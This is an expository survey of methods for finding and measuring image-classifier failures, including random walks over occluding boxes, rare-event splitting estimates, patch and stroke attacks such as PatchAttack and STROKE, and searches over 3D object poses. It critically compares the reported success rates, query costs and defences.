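For ImageNet, they sampled smooth warps that changed the labels of five photographs. All four networks mistook a bee-eater for a goldfinch and a kite for a vulture. Two networks labelled a white wolf an arctic fox and the other two labelled it a Samoyed; these warps mainly deformed the nose. The picture of a gyromitra, a wrinkled brown mushroom, came to resemble a hen, and the networks labelled it "hen" or "cock". These errors are understandable, and a warp that makes a mushroom look like a hen is arguably no longer a pure nuisance.

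The errors on the lampshade are harder to justify. The four networks labelled slightly warped versions of the image as a sea slug, a necklace, a soap dispenser and a goblet. Fawzi and Frossard conclude that the networks probably made too little use of the surrounding scene, which a warp hardly alters. Because each network made a different error, the lampshade samples probably show quirks of individual networks. The errors on the wolf fell into just two neighbouring classes, so those samples probably show a distinction that is difficult for all four networks.

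These pictures don't show how often the network fails, because the program searched for failures, the authors removed all other samples, and the paper does not report how many they removed. A network that fails on one configuration in a million could produce an equally striking page of examples if the walk happened to find those failures.

### When the walk beats plain draws

Fawzi and Frossard write that the method can sample failures efficiently even when average robustness is close to 1. Its efficiency in that case depends on how confident the classifier is on the configurations it gets right.

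Suppose failing configurations make up 0.1% of the prior and have a miss probability of 0.9. Sampling directly from the prior would find about one failure per thousand draws. If the miss probability is 0.05 everywhere else, the failures contribute 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 to $Z$, while the rest contribute 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Failures are then only 1.8% of the target, and the walk spends almost all its time on pictures that the classifier labels correctly. If the miss probability elsewhere is 0.0001, failures are 90% of the target.

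| Miss probability elsewhere | Average robustness | Failing share of the target | Chance of accepting a step out of the failing region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.949 | 1.8% | 1 in 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 8% | 1 in 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 47% | 1 in 900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 90% | 1 in 9,000 |

The last column assumes that the two configurations are equally likely under the prior. It shows that when the failing share is high, a walk that has found one group of failures will rarely leave it and reach another.

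Developers can change the balance by raising the miss probability to a power. With the fourth power, failures make up 99% of the target even in the first row, but a step out of the failing region succeeds only about once in 100,000 tries.

These shares describe where the walk ends up in the long run, but it must first find the failures. If the miss probability is exactly 0.0001 everywhere outside the failing region and the prior is flat, every ratio there is 1, so the walk accepts every step and drifts without direction until it hits the region by chance. In that case it is no better than plain draws, and probably worse, because its successive configurations are nearly the same. The method works best when confidence falls gradually toward a failure, because each small drop guides the walk closer. Engstrom and colleagues found large flat regions in the loss on MNIST, so such a slope is not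 guaranteed.

### Separate regions and short walks

Failing configurations often lie in several separate regions. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), the failures of a robot that had to grasp a can formed two main groups of camera positions, one to the right of the reference position and one to the left. A walk that starts near one group would have to cross the positions in between, where the robot mostly succeeds, to reach the other.

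With three boxes, some separate regions are duplicates. Swapping the coordinates of two boxes gives the same picture, so every failing arrangement of three boxes of different shapes appears six times in the nuisance space, and the walk needs to find only one of them. But a box over the eyes and a box over the mouth are different weak points, and a short walk may report only one.

The distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps. With steps of about 5 pixels, moving a corner by 100 pixels typically takes 400 accepted steps. Even if the program accepted all 1,000 candidate steps, a corner would typically drift by about 160 pixels, less than the width of a 224-pixel picture. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting configuration, and many of the samples are near-copies of one another.

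Researchers who want to estimate the whole distribution accurately run much longer walks. *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) used the same algorithm to infer the contents of a scene from an image. The researchers ran 20 separate walks of 30,000 samples for each test image. To reduce the influence of the starting point, they discarded an initial 1,000 samples from each walk, as many as in the entire 2016 run on faces. They also tuned the step size until the program accepted between 20% and 50% of candidates, because very small steps are nearly always accepted but barely move the walk, while large ones are mostly rejected.

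A short walk can find the examples of failures that Fawzi and Frossard wanted, but it can't show that the nose is the main weak point or that a network has no others. A developer with 10,000 queries could run ten walks from different starting points and compare the results. If the walks settle in different regions, none of them has explored the whole target distribution. Agreement between them is encouraging, but all ten may have missed the same small region.

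### Sampling at a chosen confidence

In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) extended the idea by sampling whole images instead of changes to one photograph, and by choosing how confident the classifier should be on them. For example, they can sample scenes that a classifier labels "cube" with near certainty, or digits for which it splits its confidence evenly between 8 and 9.

Asking for an exact confidence creates a difficulty. The pictures with a confidence of exactly 0.5 are so small a part of all possible pictures that a random walk would practically never land on one, and everywhere else the target would be zero. Booth and colleagues therefore accept pictures whose confidence is close to the desired value $c$:

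$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(f(x)-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p(x)$ measures how likely the picture is, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the chosen label. Booth and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.05. If the desired confidence is 1, a picture with 0.90 gets 14% of the full weight. The slope is very steep farther from 1, where a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 multiplies the weight by about 13,000. In the 2016 target, the same rise in the miss probability adds only 10%. The steep slope avoids the problem in the first row of the table above, where the walk stays mostly among configurations of no interest, but it also makes the walk very unlikely to return to lower confidence.

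To find confident errors, Booth and colleagues exclude a class from the images and search for images in which the classifier is highly confident that the class is present. They tried this on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The walk changed the objects' positions, colours and other properties. In one scene with only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. When they deleted a small red cylinder, that confidence fell to 0.1%, which identified the cylinder as the cause of the error.

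The CLEVR test set would have revealed less than the random walk did. Among its 15,000 images, Booth and colleagues found between 0 and 15 confident errors for each of four descriptions. None involved the classifier wrongly reporting two cylinders, though the walk produced such scenes. On MNIST, the classifier gave a wrong label with at least 85% confidence on 84 of the 10,000 test digits. The researchers checked these by hand and judged that 60 were mislabeled in the dataset, which leaves only 24 real errors.

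Digit images have no list of objects to vary, so Booth and colleagues trained a generative network that turns a short list of random numbers into a picture of a digit, and sampled those numbers. Because the generator and the classifier are both neural networks, the researchers could use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version of the random walk that follows gradients. They used the plain random walk for CLEVR because its rendering program has no usable gradient.

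They also used the method to compare two networks trained on photographs of house numbers. One was also trained on unlabelled MNIST digits, and it classified 71% of MNIST correctly, compared with 61% for the other. But on sampled digits where the networks were highly confident, it was right only 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the other. Booth and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the network more overconfident. However, they labelled only 100 samples per network, and the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points even if the samples are independent. The result justifies further study but doesn't establish their conclusion.

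When a search finds no failures, either the classifier lacks the weakness or the sampler missed it. Booth and colleagues faced this problem when they rarely found sharp, realistic digits that split the classifier evenly between two labels. To check the sampler, they trained another classifier to be split between each digit and the next, and the same sampler found examples for all ten pairs. So the original classifier was probably seldom split on sharp digits. A random walk over occlusion boxes could be tested the same way, by training a network with a known weak point and seeing whether the walk finds it.

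Sampling is reasonably quick for small images. On a single graphics card, 500 CLEVR samples took about 31 minutes (3.75 seconds each) and 2,000 MNIST samples took about 39 minutes (1.18 seconds each). Booth and colleagues chose those run lengths by rule of thumb because they had no reliable test for when to stop. They also say the method is limited in practice to scenes or generators with few numbers to vary.

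### Estimating very small failure probabilities

The Metropolis algorithm avoids computing $Z$, so it does not measure how common failures are. For a safety decision, one failure in a hundred is very different from one in a billion. Plain sampling can measure the first rate but not the second. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives $100/p$ as the approximate number of plain draws needed to estimate a failure probability $p$ to within 10%, so a probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion queries.

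Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multilevel splitting, a technique for rare events that dates from 1951. It needs a score $s$ that shows how close an altered picture is to an error. They take the network's raw output for the strongest wrong label and subtract the output for the correct one, so a score of zero or more means failure. Splitting breaks the failure probability into a product of larger ones:

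$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to zero. For boxes, the method would draw 10,000 configurations from the prior and query the classifier on each. It then sets the first level so that the best 1,000 reach it, discards the other 9,000, and refills the set by copying the survivors at random. To spread the copies out, it moves each one with a series of Metropolis steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The best tenth of the new set determines the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches zero.

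If the program passes six levels in this way and half of the next set fail, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.5$, or one in two million. If the network has no failures, the levels would keep rising forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report the probability as zero.

Most of the queries come from the Metropolis steps. With 10,000 configurations and 1,000 steps each, the settings in their first experiment, each level takes 10 million queries. If the failure probability is one in two million, the method would then take about 60 million queries, compared with 200 million for plain draws. At one in two billion, it would take about 90 million, compared with 200 billion.

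The first experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already proved which of 500 properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, and none for the other 328. Plain sampling missed the 8 rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

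Webb and colleagues tested image classifiers with random pixel noise. Their estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two methods, although CIFAR-10 needed more Metropolis steps. They also tested a larger network with about 2 million weights, where an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes instead of about an hour.

In another experiment, a digit classifier trained to resist noise of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. As it trained, its robustness to noise of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to noise of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds. Training against a nuisance at one strength may therefore make a network less robust to a stronger version.

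Splitting also yields failing samples. Like Fawzi and Frossard, Webb and colleagues suggest training on such samples, but neither group tried it. Webb and colleagues caution that their measure suits accidental failures better than attacks, because an attacker could exploit failures rarer than the minimum probability at which the program stops.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) reduces the computation by testing only whether the failure probability is below a chosen limit, $p_c$. The program keeps as few as two samples. At each step, it replaces the lower-scoring sample with a copy of the other, then moves the copy at random without letting its score fall below that of the discarded sample. The maximum number of queries grows with the logarithm of $1/p_c$. With two samples and a 10% risk of wrongly passing a network exactly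 at the limit, the program needs at most 56 replacements for a limit of $10^{-10}$ and 154 for $10^{-30}$.

They tested two ImageNet networks on 100 photographs each, with a limit of $10^{-15}$, and used between 1,037 and 1,537 queries per photograph on average. For ResNet-50, 81% of the photographs passed at the lowest noise level and 59% at the highest. Failures can still exist when a case passes. In an experiment on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a formal method declined to certify 112 cases, and 9 of these passed the statistical test even with a limit of $10^{-50}$.

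The stated 10% risk also assumes that each moved copy is independent of the sample it came from. This is strictly true only after infinitely many random moves, and the program made 20 on ImageNet.

Too few moves can make a network look safer than it is. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, compared the method of Webb and colleagues with walks that follow gradients. On MNIST, Webb's method needed at least 500 moves per sample at each level to reach the reference value, and its estimates were too low with fewer, while a gradient-guided walk needed only 10. On an ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-18, Webb's method estimated the failure probability as zero even with large settings, although the gradient-guided walks found failures. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate methods in general can overlook critical cases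 and so overstate robustness.

Splitting can also overestimate the failure probability. Wang and colleagues ran a standard form of splitting on 100 MNIST digits and compared it with a million random perturbations of each. The true failure probability averaged 0.40%, but splitting estimated 0.96%. They blame the hand-made score and its thresholds. In their own method, a network learns to place failing and normal samples in different regions of an abstract space, and the score measures how close a new sample is to the failing region. This method estimated 0.40%, with roughly one and a half times as many queries. However, it needs labelled failures to learn from, and a failure probability of 0.40% is not very rare. By their own rule, about 25,000 plain draws would estimate such a probability to within 10%, so the MNIST test does not establish how well learned scores work for image errors with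 a probability of one in a million.

Splitting could work better on boxes than on pixel noise because a random walk has far fewer directions to explore. Three boxes have 12 coordinates, while noise on a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 independent values. However, the gradient-guided walks that helped with noise cannot be applied directly to boxes, because box edges move in whole pixels.

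## Faster searches for harmful occlusions

The random walk in Fawzi and Frossard's 2016 paper finds harmful boxes, but they hide much of the picture. Yang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 pictures as a baseline for PatchAttack. The boxes cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.4% but covered 18% of the picture on average. The accuracy of three other networks also fell below 1%. Because the boxes already cause almost as many errors as possible, later researchers have looked for ways to cause errors with smaller occlusions and fewer queries.

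### A learned search for plain boxes

PatchAttack replaces the random walk with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called an agent makes choices, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to make highly rewarded choices more often. Yang and colleagues train a new agent, a small neural network, for every picture. One attempt has four steps:

1. The agent assigns a probability to every possible value of the first corner coordinate, and the program draws one value at random from these probabilities.
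2. The agent does the same for each further coordinate, taking the earlier choices into account. Three boxes need 12 choices, or 21 if the agent also sets the red, green and blue values of each box.
3. The program lays the boxes over the picture, queries the classifier and computes the reward.
4. The program adjusts the agent's weights so that choices with a high reward become more likely.

The reward trades error against area:

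$$r = \ln(1-y) - \frac{A}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label, $A$ is the number of covered pixels, and $\sigma$ sets the penalty for each covered pixel. Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the weight that guides the 2016 walk, which is the miss probability times the prior for boxes. With the same $\sigma$, the two methods would therefore rank configurations in the same order. But the walk visits configurations in proportion to their weight, while the agent moves toward the highest weight it can find.

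Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 2,000 and the picture has 224 by 224 pixels. Raising the miss probability from 0.01 to 0.50 then gains the agent as much as covering about 7,800 fewer pixels, or 16% of the picture. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.95 gains only as much as covering about 1,300 fewer, or less than 3%. So once the classifier is clearly wrong, the agent gains most by shrinking the boxes.

The agent reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to zero with three grey boxes that covered 6.6% of the picture. When it could also choose the colours, 5.4% was enough. The table compares these results with those of the 2016 sampler, which Yang and colleagues also ran with coloured boxes and with the textured patches described below.

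| Cover on ResNet-50 | Search | Accuracy left | Area covered | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey boxes | 2016 sampler | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| Three grey boxes | Learned | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Three coloured boxes | 2016 sampler | 0.2% | 16.9% | 10,000 |
| Three coloured boxes | Learned | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| Up to four textured patches | 2016 sampler | 1.1% | 5.4% | 3,523 |
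| Up to four textured patches | Learned | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 |

### How fair the comparison is

Yang and colleagues conclude that the learned search is much better than the sampler in both area and queries. For plain boxes, the evidence on queries is weak. The sampler always uses its full budget of 10,000 queries, though it could have stopped at the first failing configuration, and nobody reports when it found that. The agent also continues after its first success to shrink the boxes, and it used about 97% of the same budget.

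The large difference in area has several possible causes. Yang and colleagues kept the best sample for each picture but do not define "best". If they kept the one that gave the lowest confidence in the correct label, they would have favoured large boxes, and choosing the smallest failing configuration from the same 10,000 samples would have given a smaller area.

The penalty on area may also have differed. The agent's $\sigma$ must have been far below the 2,000 printed in the 2016 paper, because a value that large would have given the agent little reason to choose small boxes. If the sampler used the printed value, much of the gap comes from the penalty rather than the search method.

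The textured patches allow a better comparison. Yang and colleagues built a catalogue of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each texture is an image generated to match the texture statistics of training photographs from that class. The search chooses where to put a square patch of fixed size, which texture to use and which part of the texture to cut out. If one patch covering 4% of the picture does not cause an error, the search adds another, up to four. These patches fall between a plain box and a fully optimised adversarial patch, because the search picks a pattern from the catalogue rather than setting each pixel.

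When both methods searched these patches, the gap in area and accuracy nearly disappeared. The sampler covered 5.4% of the picture and the agent 5.1%, but the agent still used only about a third as many queries. The result was similar when the goal was a particular wrong label and the limit was ten patches. The sampler succeeded on 99.8% of pictures with an average of 14,345 queries, and the agent succeeded on 99.7% with an average of 8,643 queries.

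Yang and colleagues credit the texture catalogue for the sampler's improvement, but the fixed patch size may matter just as much. There are many more ways to place large boxes than small ones, so a walk over free corners spends most of its time among large boxes unless the penalty is strong. Fixing the patch size prevents this. Running the sampler on plain boxes of fixed size would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test. Either way, what was searched affected the covered area more than the search method did.

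### Why plain boxes seldom produce a chosen label

Making a classifier give a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any error. To target a chosen label, Yang and colleagues replaced $\ln(1-y)$ in the reward with the logarithm of the confidence in that label and raised the budget to 50,000 queries. On ResNet-50, the sampler produced the chosen label for 23% of the pictures, covering 72% of the picture on average. The agent with coloured boxes succeeded for 26% while covering 18%. Textured patches succeeded almost every time while covering about 10%.

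Yang and colleagues explain that a plain box removes information from a picture but adds none. A box over a goldfinch's head removes evidence for "goldfinch", so the top label probably becomes another small bird that already scored nearly as high. Changing the label to "leopard" requires adding evidence for a leopard, which a patch of spotted texture provides.

This limits the danger to face recognition that Fawzi and Frossard described. An intruder with a few plain covers could probably avoid being recognised, but would seldom pass as a person of their choice. But the explanation applies only to a few large boxes. Many small coloured pieces can form a pattern together, and later results show that they produce chosen labels much more often.

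### Random search and evolution

The task turned out not to need reinforcement learning. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used random search, a method from the 1960s. The program makes a random change to the current cover, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Unlike the Metropolis algorithm, it never accepts a worse candidate, so it does not sample from a distribution and can get stuck in a local minimum.

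Their loss is the network's raw output for the correct label minus the highest output for any other label, so a negative value means an error. For patches, the program alternates between four changes to the pattern and one change of position. To reduce the risk of getting stuck, it begins with large steps and shrinks them over the run. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the first moves can shift the patch by up to 168 pixels in each direction, about as far as a corner in the 2016 face experiment would drift over all 1,000 steps.

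The patches measured 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture, and the budget was 10,000 queries. Patch-RS, a random search, caused errors on 87.8% of 500 ImageNet pictures with a VGG network and on 79.5% with a ResNet-50. It needed at most about 440 queries for half of the pictures. PatchAttack's textured search succeeded on 46.1% and 49.0% under the same limits, but it was at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues designed it to place several patches. On ResNet-50, Patch-RS came close to the 82.2% reached by a method with full access to the network's gradients.

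Croce and colleagues left the 2016 sampler out of their tests because PatchAttack had already outperformed it by a wide margin. But most of that margin came from comparing plain boxes with textured patches. Nobody has published a comparison of the sampler and random search on the same covers.

They also optimised the pixels of a frame only two pixels wide around the edge of the picture, which caused errors on 90.2% of pictures with VGG and 94.0% with ResNet-50. The frame leaves nearly the whole object visible, so an optimised pattern can cause an error without hiding the features that a person would use. Plain boxes have no pattern to optimise, so a search over them depends much more on what the boxes hide.

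*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a more complex search that optimises the number, shape, position and content of patches together. (This is Zenghui Yang; Chenglin Yang led the PatchAttack work.) It first uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate covers and creates new ones by combining differences between existing ones. An evolutionary strategy then improves the content of the patches, and a further procedure merges neighbouring pieces into connected, irregular shapes. To keep the search manageable, *IMPACT* encodes each cover with fewer numbers.

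### STROKE and its simple lines

In October 2026, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, returned to plain colour. Their method lays many small, rotated rectangles over the picture, which look like scratches or pen marks. Six parameters describe each stroke:

$$s = (x_c,\; y_c,\; \theta,\; \ell,\; w,\; c)$$

The centre is at $(x_c, y_c)$, $\theta$ is the angle, $\ell$ is the length, $w$ is the width and $c$ is the colour, which consists of three numbers. In the main experiments, Gupta and colleagues fixed the size, so the program searched only over position, angle and colour. When any error counted as a success, strokes were 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide.

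The search has two phases. In the add phase, the program draws 25 random strokes, queries the classifier with each one and keeps the stroke that leaves the lowest confidence in the original label. It keeps the best of the 25 even if all of them raise the confidence slightly, then adds the next stroke in the same way. In the refine phase, it removes one stroke, redraws the others and tries 25 random replacements. It accepts a replacement only if the confidence falls below its previous value, then moves on to the next stroke. The program stops searching on a picture as soon as the classifier changes its label.

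The table gives the share of 500 pictures on which each method caused an error within 10,000 queries. The average number of queries is in brackets, counting each failed search as 10,000. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts a picture into small squares and relates them to one another.

| Network and nominal area | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1% | 92.8% (1,469) | 90.0% (1,518) | 88.2% (1,990) |
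| ResNet-50, 2% | 98.4% (796) | 96.4% (1,044) | 93.6% (1,408) |
| ViT-B/16, 1% | 95.8% (1,106) | 88.4% (1,652) | 86.2% (2,175) |
| ViT-B/16, 2% | 95.2% (1,131) | 95.0% (1,157) | 91.8% (1,524) |

STROKE leads in every row, but some of the gaps are too small to mean much. With 500 pictures, a success rate of 95% has a margin of error of about two points. Gupta and colleagues took the numbers for the other two methods from the IMPACT paper. When they ran Patch-RS themselves on ViT-B/16 at 2%, its success rate was 94.3% instead of 91.8%. That nearly closes the gap in success rate, but Patch-RS needed 2,915 queries on average.

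When the attack must produce a chosen wrong label, STROKE does better on one network and IMPACT on the other. At the 2% setting, STROKE succeeded on 43.0% of pictures with ResNet-50 and IMPACT on 57.8%, while on ViT-B/16 STROKE reached 70.8% and IMPACT 48.2%. Both of STROKE's rates are well above the 26% that PatchAttack achieved on ResNet-50 with three coloured boxes and five times the query budget, so a collection of plain pieces can evidently add misleading information.

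STROKE's clearest advantage is speed. Gupta and colleagues ran all three methods on the same graphics card, with ResNet-50 and the 2% setting. STROKE took 0.22 seconds per picture, Patch-RS 0.77 seconds and IMPACT 22.53 seconds, although IMPACT used only slightly more queries than STROKE (839 compared with 796). Most of IMPACT's time therefore goes to managing the evolutionary search. The difference matters for retraining on the failures, because at these speeds one pass over ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures would take STROKE a little over three days on that card and IMPACT about eleven months.

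### Colour, shape and refinement

Colour helps STROKE, but the method still works without it. When every stroke was white, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 95.2% on ResNet-50 and from 95.2% to 91.4% on ViT-B/16, and the searches took roughly a third more queries. Shape matters even less, as circles and ellipses of about the same area succeeded on 95% to 98% of pictures with both networks.

Refinement seems to help most when the area is small. With strokes of 18 by 2 pixels on ResNet-50, the add phase alone succeeded on 64.0% of pictures at the 1% setting, and both phases together succeeded on 84.6%. At 2%, refinement raised the rate from 95.6% to 99.4%. The version without refinement stopped when the add phase ended, while the full version could continue up to 10,000 queries, so some of the gain may come from the extra queries. A fairer test would let the shorter version restart with new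 random strokes until it had used the same query budget.

The results for ResNet-50 suggest that the area needed for an error shrinks as the search gains more freedom. Three grey boxes covered 6.6% of the picture, three coloured boxes 5.4%, and a larger number of coloured strokes about 2% or less. Croce and colleagues caused errors on 94.6% of pictures by changing 50 scattered pixels, or 0.1% of the picture. Covered area is a poor measure of how likely a failure is to happen by accident, because a phone or a branch can easily hide 7% of a scene, while nothing in ordinary use would set 50 particular pixels to particular colours.

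### A limit that is only nominal

The 1% and 2% in STROKE's results are thresholds for the average coverage of a batch of pictures, not limits on each picture. The program leaves the add phase when the average reaches the threshold or when it has added a maximum number of strokes. The average includes pictures that the program has already solved, which no longer receive strokes.

Suppose the threshold is 2%, and the classifier changes its label for 80% of the pictures after strokes have covered 0.7% of each. The other 20% would need an average coverage of 7.2% before the batch average reached 2%. The hardest pictures can therefore have far more than the stated area covered, unless the program reaches its maximum number of strokes first. The main results tables list success rates and queries but not the final area covered.

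The effect reverses for easy pictures. On VGG-16 at the 2% setting, STROKE succeeded on every picture, using 176 queries on average. That is enough for seven or eight strokes, which cover less than 1% of the picture.

Gupta and colleagues call the setting nominal and acknowledge that the methods control area differently. But the difference between a 96% and a 98% success rate depends on the hardest pictures, and STROKE may exceed the limit on those. This alone could explain its two-point lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50. Enforcing a strict limit on each picture would show whether it does.

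### From files to photographs

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the strokes still cause errors when photographed. They photographed altered pictures with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 centimetres away, without tilt, and classified the photographs with a ResNet-50. The strokes caused errors on 99% of the digital files but only 46% of the photographs. In a similar test, IMPACT caused errors on 85% of the digital files and 52% of the photographs.

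IMPACT's patches did better when photographed, even though they did worse as digital files. This is probably because a line one or two pixels wide blurs easily when a camera resamples the picture, while a larger connected patch keeps its colour and outline. Gupta and colleagues describe the test as preliminary. They report no control in which the phone photographed the unaltered pictures, so some of the errors may come from the photography itself. They also did not put strokes on real objects, where distance, angle and light would vary.

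### Networks trained against pixel noise

Pixel-noise adversarial training did not protect against any of these plain covers. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that combined such training with a step that removes noise from the network's internal features, then one of the strongest defences against noise. An attack with full access to the network lowered its accuracy from 61.6% to 45.5% after 100 steps of optimisation. Coloured boxes lowered it to zero while covering an average of 0.48% of the picture, equivalent to a single box of about 15 by 15 pixels. On the four ordinary networks, the same search had to cover between 4.1% and 6.2% of the picture.

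STROKE gave a similar result in 2026. Gupta and colleagues tested two noise-trained versions of ResNet-50, and the strokes made both misclassify 100% of the pictures. The searches took 381 and 243 queries on average, compared with 796 for the ordinary network. The loose area limit can't explain this, because so few queries allow only about 10 to 16 strokes, which cover roughly 1% to 1.5% of the picture.

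These networks learn to resist changes that are very different from a stroke. One was trained on noise that altered each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, whereas a white stroke on a dark background alters values by nearly 255. The other was trained with a limit of 3 on the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with colour values between 0 and 1. By that measure, a single stroke of 24 by 2 pixels that shifts each colour value it covers by 0.5 makes a change of 6.

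This explains why noise training does not help, but not why the noise-trained networks were easier to mislead. One possible reason is that noise training, which usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, also makes the network less confident in its correct answers, so a smaller disturbance can change them. Neither paper reports the confidences needed to check this.

Training a network to rely on shape rather than texture did no better in PatchAttack. Yang and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained this way, using pictures with randomly changed textures. Textured patches covering about 5% of the picture cut its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.5%, nearly the same result as for an ordinary ResNet-50.

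PatchGuard, a defence built specifically for patches, was the only defence that made a clear difference to STROKE. It uses a network whose internal features each depend on a small region of the picture, and it masks regions with suspicious evidence. Against PatchGuard, STROKE succeeded on 55.2% of the pictures and needed 4,817 queries on average.

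## Searching pose, lighting and generated scenes

Boxes, strokes and flat rotations alter a finished photograph, so they can't show how a classifier responds to a bus seen from above or lit from one side unless the bus was photographed that way. To test such changes, researchers describe a whole scene with numbers and search over those numbers. A renderer, the kind of program that draws the pictures in a video game, turns the numbers into an image. The classifier labels the image, and its loss guides the choice of the next scene. Booth and colleagues' random walk over scenes of cubes and spheres worked in much the same way.

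Six numbers describe the pose of a rigid object. Three give its position, and the other three are angles. Yaw turns the object left or right, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. Describing the camera and lights takes more numbers.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) searched the poses of 30 detailed 3D models, each representing a different ImageNet class from road traffic, such as school bus, fire truck and traffic light. They mostly tested Inception-v3, which has 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Before searching, they rendered 36 ordinary views of each 3D model. The network labelled 83.2% of these correctly, so the renders were realistic enough for the test, although the researchers had also used this check to help pick the 30 models from about 100.

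They then drew poses at random, with every rotation equally likely and the object at any distance up to a fixed limit. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of the poses correctly.

The 97% failure rate depends heavily on the prior over poses. A uniform prior makes an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one and includes many poses where the object is far away and small. The correct answers were concentrated at short distances. A camera in a car would record a very different mix of poses, so the 97% rate is not an estimate of how often a classifier would miss buses on the road.

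Small changes of pose are more relevant to ordinary use. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses from the 3% that the network had labelled correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw. These figures may overstate the problem for standard views, because many of the randomly chosen starting poses probably lay near the edge of a small correct region.

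Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, 797 of them with a confidence of at least 0.7. Turning an object, unlike covering it with a plain box, also creates new outlines that can resemble something else.

The researchers also report that poses misclassified by one network are often misclassified by others. They collected poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 0.9 confidence, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassified 99.9% of them. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so the selected poses were barely more difficult for it than random ones. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of the selected poses, but only 27.7% of its wrong labels matched those of Inception-v3. YOLOv3, which locates objects in pictures and was trained on a different dataset, misclassified 75.5%. Without error rates on random poses for ResNet-50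 and YOLOv3, it is hard to say how much of this reflects true transfer.

### Retraining on the bad poses

Unlike Fawzi and Frossard, Alcorn and colleagues retrained a classifier on the failures. They trained AlexNet on the ImageNet training pictures plus misclassified renders of the 30 objects. They then tested it on new random poses of the same objects and of seven other objects from the same classes. The table gives median error rates.

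| Test objects | All errors, before | All errors, after | Errors with confidence above 0.7, before | Errors with confidence above 0.7, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 33.3% |

Retraining nearly solved the problem for objects in the training set but barely helped with others. The network had learned to recognise one school bus from every side, but little of this helped it recognise a different one.

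Each class had only one 3D model, so more variety might still help, and a later experiment suggests it would. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues trained a ResNet on random views of 40 models per class. It correctly labelled 75% of new views of those models and 70% of views of models it had never seen. The task was easier, with 11 classes instead of 1,000, but accuracy was only 5 points lower on the unseen models.

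### Choosing the next scene

Random search needs nothing but a renderer and the classifier's output, and failures among random poses are common enough for it to work well.

A program can also estimate a gradient without access to the classifier's weights. It moves each number $\theta_i$ of the scene slightly up and down and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{L(\theta_i + h/2) - L(\theta_i - h/2)}{h}$$

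This method, called finite differences, takes two renders for every number at every step. A differentiable renderer avoids these repeated renders by approximating the drawing process with smooth operations. A program that has the classifier's weights can then compute the gradient through the renderer and the network together.

Alcorn and colleagues also compared the three methods on a harder task, making the network assign a specific wrong label, chosen from the 50 most frequent wrong labels for each object. The median success rate was 92% for finite differences, 78% for random search, and 32% for gradients from the differentiable renderer, which the researchers found surprisingly noisy. They caution that the 32% figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. The differentiable renderer also produced lower-quality images.

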